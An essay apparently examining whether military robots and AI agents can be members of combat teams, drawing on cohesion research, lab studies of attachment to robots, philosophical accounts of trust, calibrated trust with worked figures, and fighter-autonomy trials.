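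To address this dispute, Wong and colleagues went to Iraq in 2003 and interviewed more than 40 American troops, more than 30 Iraqi prisoners and over a dozen journalists who had travelled with American units. They asked the soldiers of both armies what had kept them going. Apart from wanting to go home, the Americans most often said they were fighting for their buddies. Nearly all the Iraqis said they had feared punishment by the ruling Baath Party. The Iraqi squads had little or no cohesion, and any close ties the men had were usually to others from their own tribe or region.

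MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006), in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?*, argued against the theory that social rather than task cohesion makes units perform well. The reply was that the Iraq study was about why soldiers keep fighting, not how well they fight. The distinction is fair, but the study didn't always keep to it. The Palm Center (2006), Belkin's research institute, quotes the study's claim that the US Army is the best in the world because its soldiers have an unmatched level of trust. The comparison with Iraqi units can't settle the question either, because those units were also badly led, badly trained and at less than half strength, and they faced a much stronger enemy. Any of these could explain why they gave up.

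On this evidence, MacCoun is probably right about performance, and Wong and colleagues are probably right about what soldiers feel they are fighting for.

#### Why the dispute matters for machines

A supply vehicle that gets ammunition through every night helps a platoon do its job even if nobody likes it. If units are effective because of task cohesion, an army loses little by replacing a soldier with a competent machine that nobody is attached to. But if soldiers fight for each other, every such replacement removes one of the people the others were fighting for.

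Some research on human teams supports including a machine. Knouse (1998), in *Keeping "On Task"*, explored task cohesion, or commitment to the job, in military teams with diverse members, who bring more perspectives to a problem but bond less easily. A machine is about as different from its colleagues as a member can be, so task cohesion may be the only kind it can help with. The sociologist Anthony King also emphasises training and tactics, which a machine can learn, over wider social ties. But his view is contested. He argued with Guy Siebold for years in the journal *Armed Forces & Society*, where *Combat, Cohesion, and Controversy* continued the debate by reviewing his book. In *Broadening the perspective on military cohesion* (King, 2021), he answers a different critic, Ilmari Käihkö, who complained that scholars in the debate take Western societies and states for granted. The Iraqi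 prisoners' loyalties to tribe and region give that complaint some force.

A little evidence also comes from soldiers using real machines. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports on crews who operated armed uncrewed vehicles alongside a crewed one in live-fire exercises. The crews often reached the qualifying gunnery scores, although trust across the crew was only low to moderate. So a crew can apparently meet a standard without much closeness, at least on a firing range. But the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, so the scores may be due in large part to people doing the machines' work.

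### The argument from vulnerability

Greenberg and Marble, whose complaint about the word "team" was that it loses the idea of vulnerability on its way to a machine, provide the material for a stronger objection. Applied to solidarity, it runs as follows:

1. To show solidarity is to be ready to accept a loss, or the risk of one, for fellow members.
2. Only a being for which things can go badly can accept a loss.
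3. Nothing can go badly for a machine of the kind that armed forces now have.
4. So no such machine can show solidarity.

Most of what *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* says about vulnerability supports the third premise. Autonomous systems don't care whether they survive, and they have "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". Training one with rewards only means that its software adjusts itself to raise a number, and punishment doesn't deter it. If an autonomous wingman fails, the pilot flying with it may die. Even if she lives, she may be disappointed in it and anxious about the next flight, which Greenberg and Marble also count as a harm. They object to engineers who replace vulnerability with risk, because risk is a probability attached to an outcome and leaves out who gets hurt.

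People recognise one another as persons, whereas a camera that can tell a man from a dog doesn't recognise anybody in this sense. Greenberg and Marble don't think this difference depends on species, and they leave open whether a machine could ever become a person.

The journalists in Iraq provide some unexpected support for connecting solidarity with vulnerability. They carried no weapons for the unit and had no part in its mission, but they slept in the same dirt and came under the same fire, and most of them ended up close to the soldiers. One said that the men were suspicious of him until he had faced the same threats and hardships. Another, who had been through a drive into Baghdad full of ambushes, was offered the chance to skip the next one. He went because staying behind would have felt like abandoning the soldiers. Unlike a good military robot, these journalists shared the danger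 but were useless to the task, and the soldiers still accepted them. The journalists are describing their own acceptance, though, and some may have flattered themselves.

#### Objections to the premises

The first premise requires readiness to accept loss, so cases where little is actually lost don't undermine it. A dying soldier who covers his section's retreat gives up only a few minutes of life, but nobody thinks less of his solidarity for that. He would presumably have stayed even if he had had forty years to lose, so he meets the premise. A robot that covers the retreat isn't ready to accept a loss of any size, even though the same act would involve a loss for a person.

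The third premise is more open to doubt. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes badly if their desires go unfulfilled, however they feel about it. AI agents pursue goals, and if those goals were desires, an AI wingman shot down on the way to its target would lose something. Greenberg and Marble deny that designed systems have true motivations, but they wrote in January 2023, before today's agents existed. Better planning alone wouldn't refute them, since an agent could plan brilliantly and feel nothing. But nobody has a reliable test for whether an artificial system has interests of its own, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

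It would also be hard to say what the wingman had lost in a crash. Unlike a soldier, it could have several hundred copies, if the same software flies every other aircraft in the fleet. The crash would then destroy one airframe and perhaps the record of one mission, while everything else carried on in the other aircraft.

### A robot in a soldier's place

According to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*, the US Army wants machines rather than soldiers to make first contact with the enemy, and it planned to field its first human-machine platoon in the 2027 fiscal year. *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) reports that Christine Wormuth, then Army Secretary, described the goal as "no blood for first contact".

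Suppose a lieutenant needs to know whether the enemy holds a barn. A few years ago he would have sent a private to look. Now he sends a robot, and a machine gun in the barn destroys it. The private lives because the robot went instead. We would naturally say the robot was sacrificed for the private, but this could mean only that the lieutenant used it up, as he might a smoke grenade.

A more autonomous robot makes the case harder. Suppose its software weighs possible losses, and its engineers have set the loss of the robot at 1 and the death of a soldier at 1,000. The private is crossing the yard when the gun swings towards him. The robot calculates that it can draw the fire by driving into the open, and does so without being ordered to. A devoted comrade would have done the same, so the robot shows solidarity in the functional sense.

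But the 1 is the value the army puts on the robot. If the robot is destroyed, the army buys a new one, and the platoon does its next patrol without one. If an engineer had typed 2,000 instead of 1, the robot would have stayed behind the wall while the gunner shot the private, and it would be strange to call it a coward. The robot's behaviour depends on how much somebody else wants to keep it, so its loss looks like an expenditure by the army.

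Armies treat people as expendable too. A general who orders a section to hold a bridge to the last man accepts that they may all die, and his staff may have estimated the casualties beforehand in much the same way as the losses of vehicles. But a soldier who could slip away, and stays because the others are staying, also makes a sacrifice of his own. The robot makes no such sacrifice, because only the army decides to expend it.

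The army has good reason to hope that a robot can't lose anything that matters to it. It is better for the lieutenant to send the robot than the private because nobody gets hurt. If the robot could lose something that mattered to it, he would be ordering one member of the team to die for another, and he would need to justify that to both. A stronger case for the machine's solidarity would therefore weaken the case for sending it to the barn.

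Behaviour towards the robot can be just as ambiguous. Greenberg and Marble describe a virtual-reality game in which a person and a robot must cooperate to escape rooms with heights and pits full of hazards. The robot can save or betray the player, and the researchers look at who does the dangerous jobs. Greenberg and Marble use the game to illustrate the question, not to report results. A player who lets the robot make a dangerous jump may regard it as a brave friend or as a piece of equipment, and an observer can't tell which from her choice.

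### Soldiers who grow attached to robots

Some soldiers have feelings for their robots, whatever the robots can or can't feel. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they worked with. One, whom she calls Brady, named his robot Elly and coaxed it along as he worked the controls. Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, quote him as saying that such robots are "kind of part of the family, almost". The infantrymen whom Wong and colleagues interviewed spoke of each other as family without that qualification, and one squad had started calling its leader "Dad".

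Carpenter's interviewees knew that the robots were tools, and some were angry at losing an expensive one, but some also felt a sense of loss. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) cites this research for the more worrying observation that squads who had bonded with their robots hesitated to send them into danger. Twenty-three interviews are enough to establish that such attachment exists, but not how common it is or how often it changes a decision.

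In the most dramatic case, a soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. If he did it for the robot's sake, he was showing solidarity with something that could not know or care that he came. But without the robot, his unit might have had to send a person to the next bomb, so he may have risked his life for that person. He may also have wanted to keep the robot out of enemy hands. The story as usually told doesn't include his reasons, so it is poor evidence that soldiers feel solidarity with robots, though people often use it that way.

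Two experiments that Schömbs and colleagues describe show that concern for a robot's usefulness can easily be mistaken for concern for the robot. In the first, participants donated more to repair a robot when the researchers described it in technical terms than when they gave it a personality. In the second, the researchers explained what the repair was for, and participants donated slightly more when the robot had a personality. The researchers suspected that the personality had distracted people in the first experiment from the practical need for the repair.

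### What happens in laboratory teams

Experiments can separate these motives better than anecdotes can. Fraune has run several in which people decide who will suffer an unpleasant noise. In the 2020 study, 81 students at New Mexico State University took part in groups of four, and each group formed two teams of two people and two robots. For 45 of the students, the robots were small humanoids that introduced themselves in English, while the other 36 had round, wheeled robots that beeped.

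The teams competed to guess the prices of objects such as couches and watches. After each round, the computer picked someone from the winning team to give noise blasts to all eight players, themselves included. The choices ran from 80 to 135 decibels, and a chart showed the threshold of pain at 120. No two players could get the same level, so a student couldn't treat everyone equally. The game was rigged, and each student actually played alone against simulated answers. Nobody received more than 100 decibels.

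Students gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other, and softer blasts to people than to robots. They favoured robots on their own team over people on the other, so team membership mattered more than being human. They treated the humanoid robots more like people than they treated the beeping ones. Fraune had found the same basic pattern in earlier studies with small cup-shaped robots that had little more than a head and eyes. In one, the blasts for teammates averaged about 0.8 times the level of those for opponents.

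Remarkably, students were willing to give a person a painful noise to spare a machine they had met minutes earlier. But this isn't quite solidarity as defined here, because the cost fell on an opponent rather than on the students themselves. The earlier studies are more informative about costs to oneself. In one of them, participants gave their human teammate about the same noise as they gave themselves, and across the studies participants favoured human teammates over robot ones. They therefore probably spared themselves ahead of their robots, at least generally.

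The experimenter had also told the students that the robots heard much as people do and found the noise about as unpleasant. The students may not have fully believed this, since participants in Fraune's earlier work rated robots as less able to have experiences. Still, her results can't show how people would treat a teammate they were sure felt nothing.

#### Sharing a robot's wins and losses

de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, measured feelings instead of noise. Participants played an online game in which they pressed a key as soon as a black square turned white. The faster pair won five points in each round, and the slower pair lost two. After every round, participants used sliders to rate how good and how bad they felt about the result for each player. The researchers counted feeling good about a player's win, or bad about a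 loss, as empathy. Feeling good about a loss was schadenfreude, pleasure in someone else's misfortune.

De Jong and colleagues ran four experiments. The first, with 81 people, only checked that the game produced the intended feelings. In the second, 37 people played in teams they believed were all human, but the other players were computer programs. The third had 87 participants and introduced Cozmo, a small machine-like robot, and the fourth had 93 and used the humanoid Nao. Participants consistently felt more empathy for their own team and more schadenfreude towards the other. The researchers expected this bias to be stronger for people than for robots, and stronger for Nao than for Cozmo, but the results supported neither prediction. People who identified more with their team showed a stronger bias.

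These results suggest that an arbitrary team label is enough to make people take a robot's side, even if it doesn't look human. But partners won and lost together, so someone who felt good when her robot partner won had also just won five points herself. Some of what the researchers count as empathy may therefore be pleasure at her own success, which could also explain why it made so little difference whether her partner was a robot.

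#### Looks and descriptions

The studies don't agree on whether a human appearance matters. Fraune found that people treated robots more like humans when the robots looked human, but Schömbs and colleagues found no significant effect. In their online experiment, 180 people followed a robot's instructions to complete a task. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid, and half saw an industrial arm. Within each half, some participants read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends, while others read about its sensors and joints. Afterwards they could sign a petition for the robot, write in its guestbook or leave. Neither the robot's body nor its description significantly affected their empathy or their choice. A follow-up analysis found tentative evidence that some people are more inclined to see human qualities in machines, but the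 researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so the finding needs a separate test.

Schömbs and colleagues describe a study in which participants imagined they could save a group of people from death by sacrificing a single agent. The agent was a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. Participants were less willing to sacrifice it if it was described in human terms, whatever it looked like. A lieutenant who is fond of a robot may face a similar choice in reality.

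None of these teams was much like an infantry section. The participants were mostly students or online volunteers, they belonged to their teams for about an hour at most, and nobody was in danger. The soldiers in Iraq said their bonds took weeks and months to form. The experiments show how little it takes for people to favour a machine on their own side, but they provide almost no evidence of what a soldier would do for one after a year in the field.

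### Whether one-sided solidarity is worth having

Even if only the soldier feels solidarity, an army might want to encourage it. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) reviews reasons to expect this solidarity and reasons to worry about it. Drawing on Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval's *Saving Private Robot* (2021), which covers the risks and advantages of such attachment, Johnson predicts that soldiers will be most likely to see human traits in machines when their survival depends on a close-knit team, or when they feel threatened or alone. Combat often involves all of these conditions. Seeing a machine as somewhat human can help soldiers accept it, cooperate with it and cope with a flood of information, and designers sometimes encourage this for these reasons. Johnson acknowledges that much of his argument is speculative, because unclassified military studies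 are scarce and he relies mainly on civilian ones.

Attachment to a machine might also give a soldier some of the benefits of comradeship. Wong and colleagues found that cohesion lets soldiers stop worrying about their own safety because they believe somebody else is watching out for them. One driver explained that he could keep his eyes on the road because his friend Taylor was looking everywhere else. Cameras could watch every direction continuously, and a driver who was fond of them might relax in the same way. But Taylor's friend also knew that Taylor cared about him and would hug him if he looked low. He could expect Taylor to notice trouble without being told to look for it, and expecting the same of cameras could be a dangerous mistake.

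The dangers of attachment are easier to picture. A soldier may risk his life to save a machine meant to save his. He may also keep his favourite robot back and walk up to the bomb himself. That is worse, because the army then bears the expense of the robot and still has a casualty. Kamil Mamak and Kaja Kowalczewska argue that military robots should not look like humans, partly because soldiers might take such risks for them. This sounds sensible but probably isn't enough, because a crew can still give a machine with wheels a name and a life story. Brady's Elly was a tracked vehicle with an arm, and De Jong and colleagues found no consistent effect of human likeness.

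Attachment to a robot may also endanger people outside the team. Fraune asks what else people might do for a robot if they will subject a human opponent to painful noise to spare one. A soldier who is furious about losing a robot could fire too readily at the house the shot came from. The law of armed conflict allows a commander to count a robot's military value when he weighs an attack against the expected harm to civilians, but not his soldiers' affection for it. Solidarity among people can also lead soldiers to harm outsiders, as the history of the Wehrmacht shows, but in that case the soldier is at least protecting someone who can die.

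By contrast, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (2020) that being a good colleague is mostly a matter of behaviour, and that a robot can meet many of the usual criteria. They think a robot can more easily be a good colleague than a good friend or lover, because we care more about what goes on inside friends and lovers. On this view, someone who values a robot as a colleague isn't necessarily making a mistake.

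This argument is persuasive for some military teams. A staff officer can reasonably call a planning agent a good colleague if it does careful work and points out her errors, whether or not it would die for her. The argument is less persuasive for an infantry section. The soldiers in Iraq said they had to trust each other more than their own parents, wives or girlfriends, and one said that causing a comrade's death would be worse than dying himself. They clearly cared about one another's inner lives, and by Nyholm and Smids's reasoning, that standard would be much harder for a robot to meet.

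### What machines do to the bonds between people

Even a robot that soldiers don't love could affect how they feel about each other. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, warns that building cohesive small units is hard even without machines. In the best units, soldiers can recognise each other in the dark by their outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. RAND expects lessons from civilian workplaces to help armies add AI to such groups, but only with a lot of adaptation.

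In the interviews from Iraq, much of the closeness that soldiers described had grown out of boredom. They sat in a hole for hours, scanning back and forth, with nobody to talk to but the man beside them. After a month or so they had talked about everything, including their problems at home. They also kept each other awake. An army would readily give this job to a machine, since a sensor doesn't get sleepy. The soldiers would get more rest, but they might not get to know each other as well.

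The number of people in a team matters too. Dooley and Miles report that the US Army hopes one soldier will eventually control many robots. A platoon that once put four people in a vehicle might put two in it and surround it with machines. Each person would then have fewer comrades to rely on, and the loss of one would leave a much larger gap. If the machines also let soldiers spread out over more ground, the soldiers would spend less time together.

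Machines could also change what soldiers are willing to talk about. A soldier may tell another that his marriage is failing, but keep it to himself if a talking robot is next to them and he doesn't know who reads its records.

But a robot can also bring people together. A crew that has given its robot a name, a personality and a list of bad habits shares a joke that outsiders don't. If a bomb destroys the robot and the crew holds a mock funeral, the soldiers attend it together. Their attachment to the robot may be one-sided, but it gives them something in common, much as a ship's cat might.

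Armies will need to measure these effects separately. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a study in which cadets and laboratory researchers examine trust and cohesion in teams that include an AI agent. The researchers hope to adjust both through the interface design, the agent's behaviour, and the timing and amount of its messages. But if they gave the whole crew a single cohesion score, two soldiers who got on well with the software and hardly spoke to each other could look like a close-knit team.

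## Trust and reliance

A soldier can trust a machine with her life without feeling close to it. Few paratroopers are fond of their parachutes, but they trust them, and they also trust the riggers who pack them. If a paratrooper's parachute fails because of a hidden flaw in the cloth, she is unlucky, but if it fails because the rigger skipped a step to finish early, he has let her down, and the other paratroopers may never forgive him. "Trust" describes her attitude to both the parachute and the rigger, but most definitions of trust fit one attitude better than the other.

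### Vulnerability and betrayal

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Theirs is one of the most widely used definitions. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to her, and accepts the risk that he won't, even if she can't monitor or control him. Ability, benevolence and integrity make him worth trusting, and integrity here means keeping to principles she finds acceptable.

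Most of this fits a machine. A pilot who sends an uncrewed wingman to jam a radar, and then flies within the radar's range, is vulnerable to what the wingman does. The wingman may have the ability to do the job, and it can keep to rules she accepts. Benevolence fits less well, but Mayer and colleagues treat ability, benevolence and integrity as grounds for trust, not as part of its definition. They had people in mind, and limited the definition to trust in a party that seems to the person trusting it to act with a will of its own. A wingman could seem that way to the pilot even if it has no will.

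In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone requires relying on their goodwill towards you. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill. Someone who trusts a friend leaves something she cares about where he could harm it, and expects him not to.

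On Baier's account, the pilot relies on her machine wingman much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If the machine turns back in the middle of the attack, she may die, but it has not betrayed her, because it never had any goodwill towards her. An engineer who hid a fault in its software could betray her, and so could a commander who knew about the fault and sent her anyway.

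Goodwill may be slightly the wrong requirement for trust. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. A private can trust a sergeant who can't stand her, because he takes his duties seriously. But replacing goodwill with a sense of duty still excludes the wingman, which has no obligations to its pilot. A machine can therefore be trusted in Mayer and colleagues' sense, but Baier's account excludes any machine that lacks goodwill or obligations.

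### Two targeting systems

Both definitions treat trust as one attitude, but the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2021) studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust and found that the words form four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust. People usually want both from another person but care mainly about performance in a machine. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire also lets people answer that a word doesn't fit, such as "sincere" for a missile.

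The philosopher Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses these dimensions to compare two targeting systems. One dependably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but does not account for nearby civilians. The other strikes less dependably because its designers built in safeguards that can stop an attack. Wood argues that asking which system is more trustworthy wrongly assumes that one scale can measure both.

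Suppose each system meets 100 enemy vehicles. It may lawfully attack 80 of them, but the other 20 are so close to civilians that attacking them would be unlawful.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on the 80 lawful targets | 76 | 68 |
| Hits on the 20 vehicles it should leave alone | 19 | 1 |
| Total hits | 95 | 69 |
| Right outcomes (lawful hits, plus vehicles correctly left unhit) | 77 | 87 |

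An air force will prefer the first system if it counts hits (95 to 69) and the second if it counts right outcomes (87 to 77). Counting right outcomes is the better measure, but it is still misleading because it gives equal weight to a truck that gets away and a strike that kills a family. It also credits the first system for aiming at a vehicle near civilians and missing.

Wood adds that trust depends on the mission, so peacekeepers may distrust a very lethal drone that a regular unit fighting another army finds highly trustworthy. This is only partly right. In a desert with no civilians, only the first row of the table matters, and the first system is better, by 76 to 68. But the law on protecting civilians binds both forces, so the regular unit has no better reason than the peacekeepers to trust the first system near a town.

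The second system's restraint may also have little to do with moral trust. Engineers can test restraint the same way they test aim, by showing the system vehicles near civilians and counting how often it fires, so they could call it one more capability. Wood admits that calling a machine ethical is awkward, and suggests that safeguards may show that the people who deployed it are sincere about the laws of war. It seems more plausible to attribute sincerity to those people than to the machine, but then we would be placing moral trust in them.

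Wood thinks that even a system whose workings nobody can follow could earn trust in at least three of the four ways, the exception being sincerity, by performing well in enough tests. He argues that trust can't require transparency, because we trust other people without seeing into their minds. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a captain who has never met her new lieutenant already knows a lot about how people behave when they are tired or frightened. She has no comparable knowledge of a new model, and its test record may not cover the conditions she meets.

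Explanations from the machine don't always help either. Wood points out that a system that sometimes gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none, because users of the second system know they have to judge for themselves.

### Grounds for trusting an autonomous weapon

Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) argue in "Trust but Verify" that soldiers currently have no good way to come to trust an autonomous weapon. One kind of trust, which people can have in a rifle or a bridge, needs only evidence that the thing is predictable. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough for this kind of trust in the changing conditions of war, because armed forces want it to respond to situations that nobody specified in advance.

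A soldier can have a deeper kind of trust in a human comrade. She knows his values, beliefs and dispositions, so she has a fair idea of what he will do in a situation new to both of them. Roff and Danks think she would need similar trust in an autonomous weapon, but that the usual ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons don't let it develop. If a system arrives shortly before a deployment, soldiers don't know it well enough to trust it in this way. Roff and Danks therefore consider changes to those practices that would give soldiers a chance to understand the system.

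One can reply that predictability is a matter of degree. A commander can limit an autonomous weapon to an area, a period and a type of target for which she has good evidence that it works reliably, and rely on it only there. Her pilots can also learn how it tends to behave by flying with it for months, whether or not it has anything like values. The In the Moment trials even tried to give an AI a medic's priorities. So the argument is much stronger against a weapon with wide freedom in unfamiliar conditions than against a wingman that flies itself but fires only when a person authorises the shot.

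But a software update can undo months of familiarity. A pilot who has learned that her autonomous wingman turns early near a boundary may then find that it turns late. People change too, but they rarely all change overnight in the same way. Roff and Danks's demand for shared training is therefore reasonable, and air forces would have to repeat some of it after each major update.

#### Ryan's objection to the word

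Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for "trustworthy AI". Some accounts of trust, like Baier's, require the trusted party to be capable of feelings such as goodwill. Others require that it can be responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks AI meets neither requirement. A third kind of account requires only a rational expectation that the other party will perform. AI can meet that requirement, but he thinks such accounts describe reliance rather than trust.

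He also worries that the word "trust" can obscure who is responsible. An officer who approved a strike without checking it can say "I trusted the system" and sound like the victim of a deceitful colleague. The people who built the system may also find this way of talking convenient.

One could reply that Ryan is only arguing about a word, since Mayer and colleagues can define trust as they like. A more interesting reply comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who tests her rope every few seconds still relies on it, because she will fall if it breaks. Her attitude is different once she stops thinking about the rope, but the word "reliance" covers both cases. On Nguyen's view, she now trusts the rope and may even feel betrayed if it snaps.

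Air forces that want a pilot to trust her machine wingman hope she will stop watching it and attend to the fight. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude fits this fairly well, which gives them a good reason to keep using the word "trust". But he doesn't show that the wingman could owe the pilot anything, and Ryan's worry about responsibility remains. An unquestioning attitude is also dangerous when the wingman reaches its limits, which is why engineers usually want trust to rise and fall with performance.

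### Calibrated trust

Engineers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how well a system performs in the current conditions. John Lee and Katrina See made this idea central to their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. People who trust a system more than its performance justifies will act on its mistakes, while those who trust it too little will ignore it when it could help them.

Suppose an operator has to decide whether vehicles are hostile, with advice from a recognition system. The numbers here are invented. The system is right in 95% of cases in normal conditions, but in only 70% when the enemy jams its sensors. The operator alone is right in 85% of cases in either condition.

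If she can tell when the system is being jammed, she should follow it in normal conditions and use her own judgement under jamming. If she can't, she has to choose one policy for all cases. Let p be the share of cases affected by jamming. If she always follows the system, the share of correct decisions is

0.95(1 − p) + 0.70p = 0.95 − 0.25p

This is higher than her own 0.85 only while p is below 0.40, so she does better by following the system only while jamming affects fewer than 40% of cases.

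| Share of cases under jamming | Always follows the system | Always decides alone | Follows it only without jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 85% | 93% |
| 40% | 85% | 85% | 91% |
| 60% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

The last column shows how much a good warning light helps. At 40%, an operator who can recognise jamming gets six more cases in a hundred right than one who can't, with the same system. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy from trials in which a fifth of the cases were jammed, but that average would be a poor guide for an operator whose sensors were being jammed.

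An enemy can also change p. If he learns that operators always follow the system, he has a reason to jam it more often. Past frequencies are therefore a weaker guide in war than in a field such as medical screening, where no opponent adapts to the procedures.

The operator's own accuracy of 85% can change as well. Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser to the US Department of the Air Force, asked in October 2026 what would happen to people's skills if AI did all the work, according to MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*. Suppose the operator follows the system for a year, gets out of practice, and drops to 75%. Following the system is now the better choice as long as jamming affects fewer than 80% of cases. Her dependence has become more rational only because her own judgement has got worse, and she will have to rely on that weaker judgement when she does recognise jamming.

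To calibrate her trust in a system, an operator needs to know how often it is right and under what conditions. She doesn't need to consider whether it has goodwill. She could calibrate her trust in a barometer perfectly in the same way, though nobody would call a barometer a teammate. Calibrated trust is probably the most useful thing an air force can aim for, but it doesn't establish whether the machine belongs to the team.

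### What pilots do when software flies

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy by having software dogfight. In simulated trials in August 2020, software from Heron Systems won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. This is good evidence that the software could fight well in a simulator, but it had accurate information about its opponent's position that a real aircraft might lack.

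To study trust, researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in the cockpit of a two-seat L-29 training jet. A safety pilot in front handled the controls, but it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. His own task was to manage a wider battle on a display. The researchers recorded his physical responses and where he looked. If he kept glancing outside to check what the aircraft was doing, he presumably trusted the AI less than if he kept his eyes on the display.

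This is a better measure than asking a pilot whether he trusts AI, because it records what he does while software controls his aircraft. But his behaviour may not reflect trust. He may ignore the manoeuvres because he is overloaded, or look outside because he is curious. To find out whether his trust is calibrated, researchers would have to vary how well the software flies and check whether he looks outside more often when it flies badly.

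The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. They were vulnerable, since the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. But the fact that they didn't intervene is weak evidence that they trusted the AI, because even a pilot who completely distrusted it would have left it on if nothing went wrong, since his job was to test it.

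Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft in 2024. At an event in July 2026, he recalled a mock fight in which both aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). Whenever they reached that floor, the AI brought the aircraft back up and returned to the manoeuvre. Kendall judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. He also said that once one is confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". His flight supports some confidence in the AI's flying but gives no evidence about choosing whom to kill, which involves the kind of judgement that separates Wood's two systems.

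Some American fighters have software that takes over and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots about this technology. The pilots' trust varied with their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. The system might one day save them while they were unconscious, which is about as close as a survey can come to the vulnerability Mayer and colleagues describe. But the survey recorded only what pilots said, so it can't show whether their trust matched the system's performance.

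### Following bad advice

Experiments on target recognition give more reason to worry about too much trust. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined that they controlled an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds.

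The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants still reversed their decisions in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. In one of the two experiments, a more humanlike robot was slightly more persuasive, but the plainer ones also changed most people's minds.

The participants were civilians with no chance to learn how bad the robot was, and had reason to assume the researchers had given them a useful one. Trained operators might do better. The images also went by so quickly that participants were unsure of their own memories, which made it more reasonable to defer to the robot. But soldiers also see targets briefly and often have to act before they are sure.

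Training helps, but a little knowledge of AI may lead people to rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those who knew a bit more tended to follow it too readily, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. A half-day introduction to AI might therefore increase overreliance among an air force's operators.

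#### When there is no time to check

Following a machine under time pressure can be the right choice. Rice, Hughes and colleagues found in *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains Under Time Pressure* (2008) that people relied more on an automated aid when they were rushed, and that this could improve their results. The worked example shows why. If hurry reduces the operator's accuracy from 85% to 75%, she should follow the system in more conditions than before. But hurry also gives her less time to notice jamming.

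On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

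Blaming only the crew's trust would be unfair. They checked for a friendly identification signal, but the Tornado's identification equipment wasn't working, so the check gave them another reason to fire. They were also defending themselves against what seemed to be an incoming missile, and a long delay could have killed them. A person who approves each shot adds little protection if the machine supplies nearly everything she knows about the target.

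### What the Air Force debated in September 2026

By September 2026, the debate had shifted from aircraft that follow scripts to AI agents that find their own solutions. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) wrote that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Comfort is a doubtful goal, because Holbrook's participants were apparently comfortable enough with random advice to act on it.

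The most detailed proposal came from Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first in the Air Force to operate a collaborative combat aircraft. Pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour by an aircraft as a malfunction. But in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, written in his own name, Search (2026) argues that an agent may do something both unexpected and correct. A pilot who rejects everything she didn't foresee gives up most of the benefit of flying with an agent.

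Search describes a first live flight in which the agent had only to hold an altitude and speed and stay inside an area on the map. The task would have been easy for a human pilot or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent made an inappropriate turn, and Search took over and sent the aircraft on a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. He concludes that the Air Force should classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. The agent might, for instance, adapt more easily to a switch from supporting ground troops to a different mission than to a switch from a rectangular area to an oddly shaped one.

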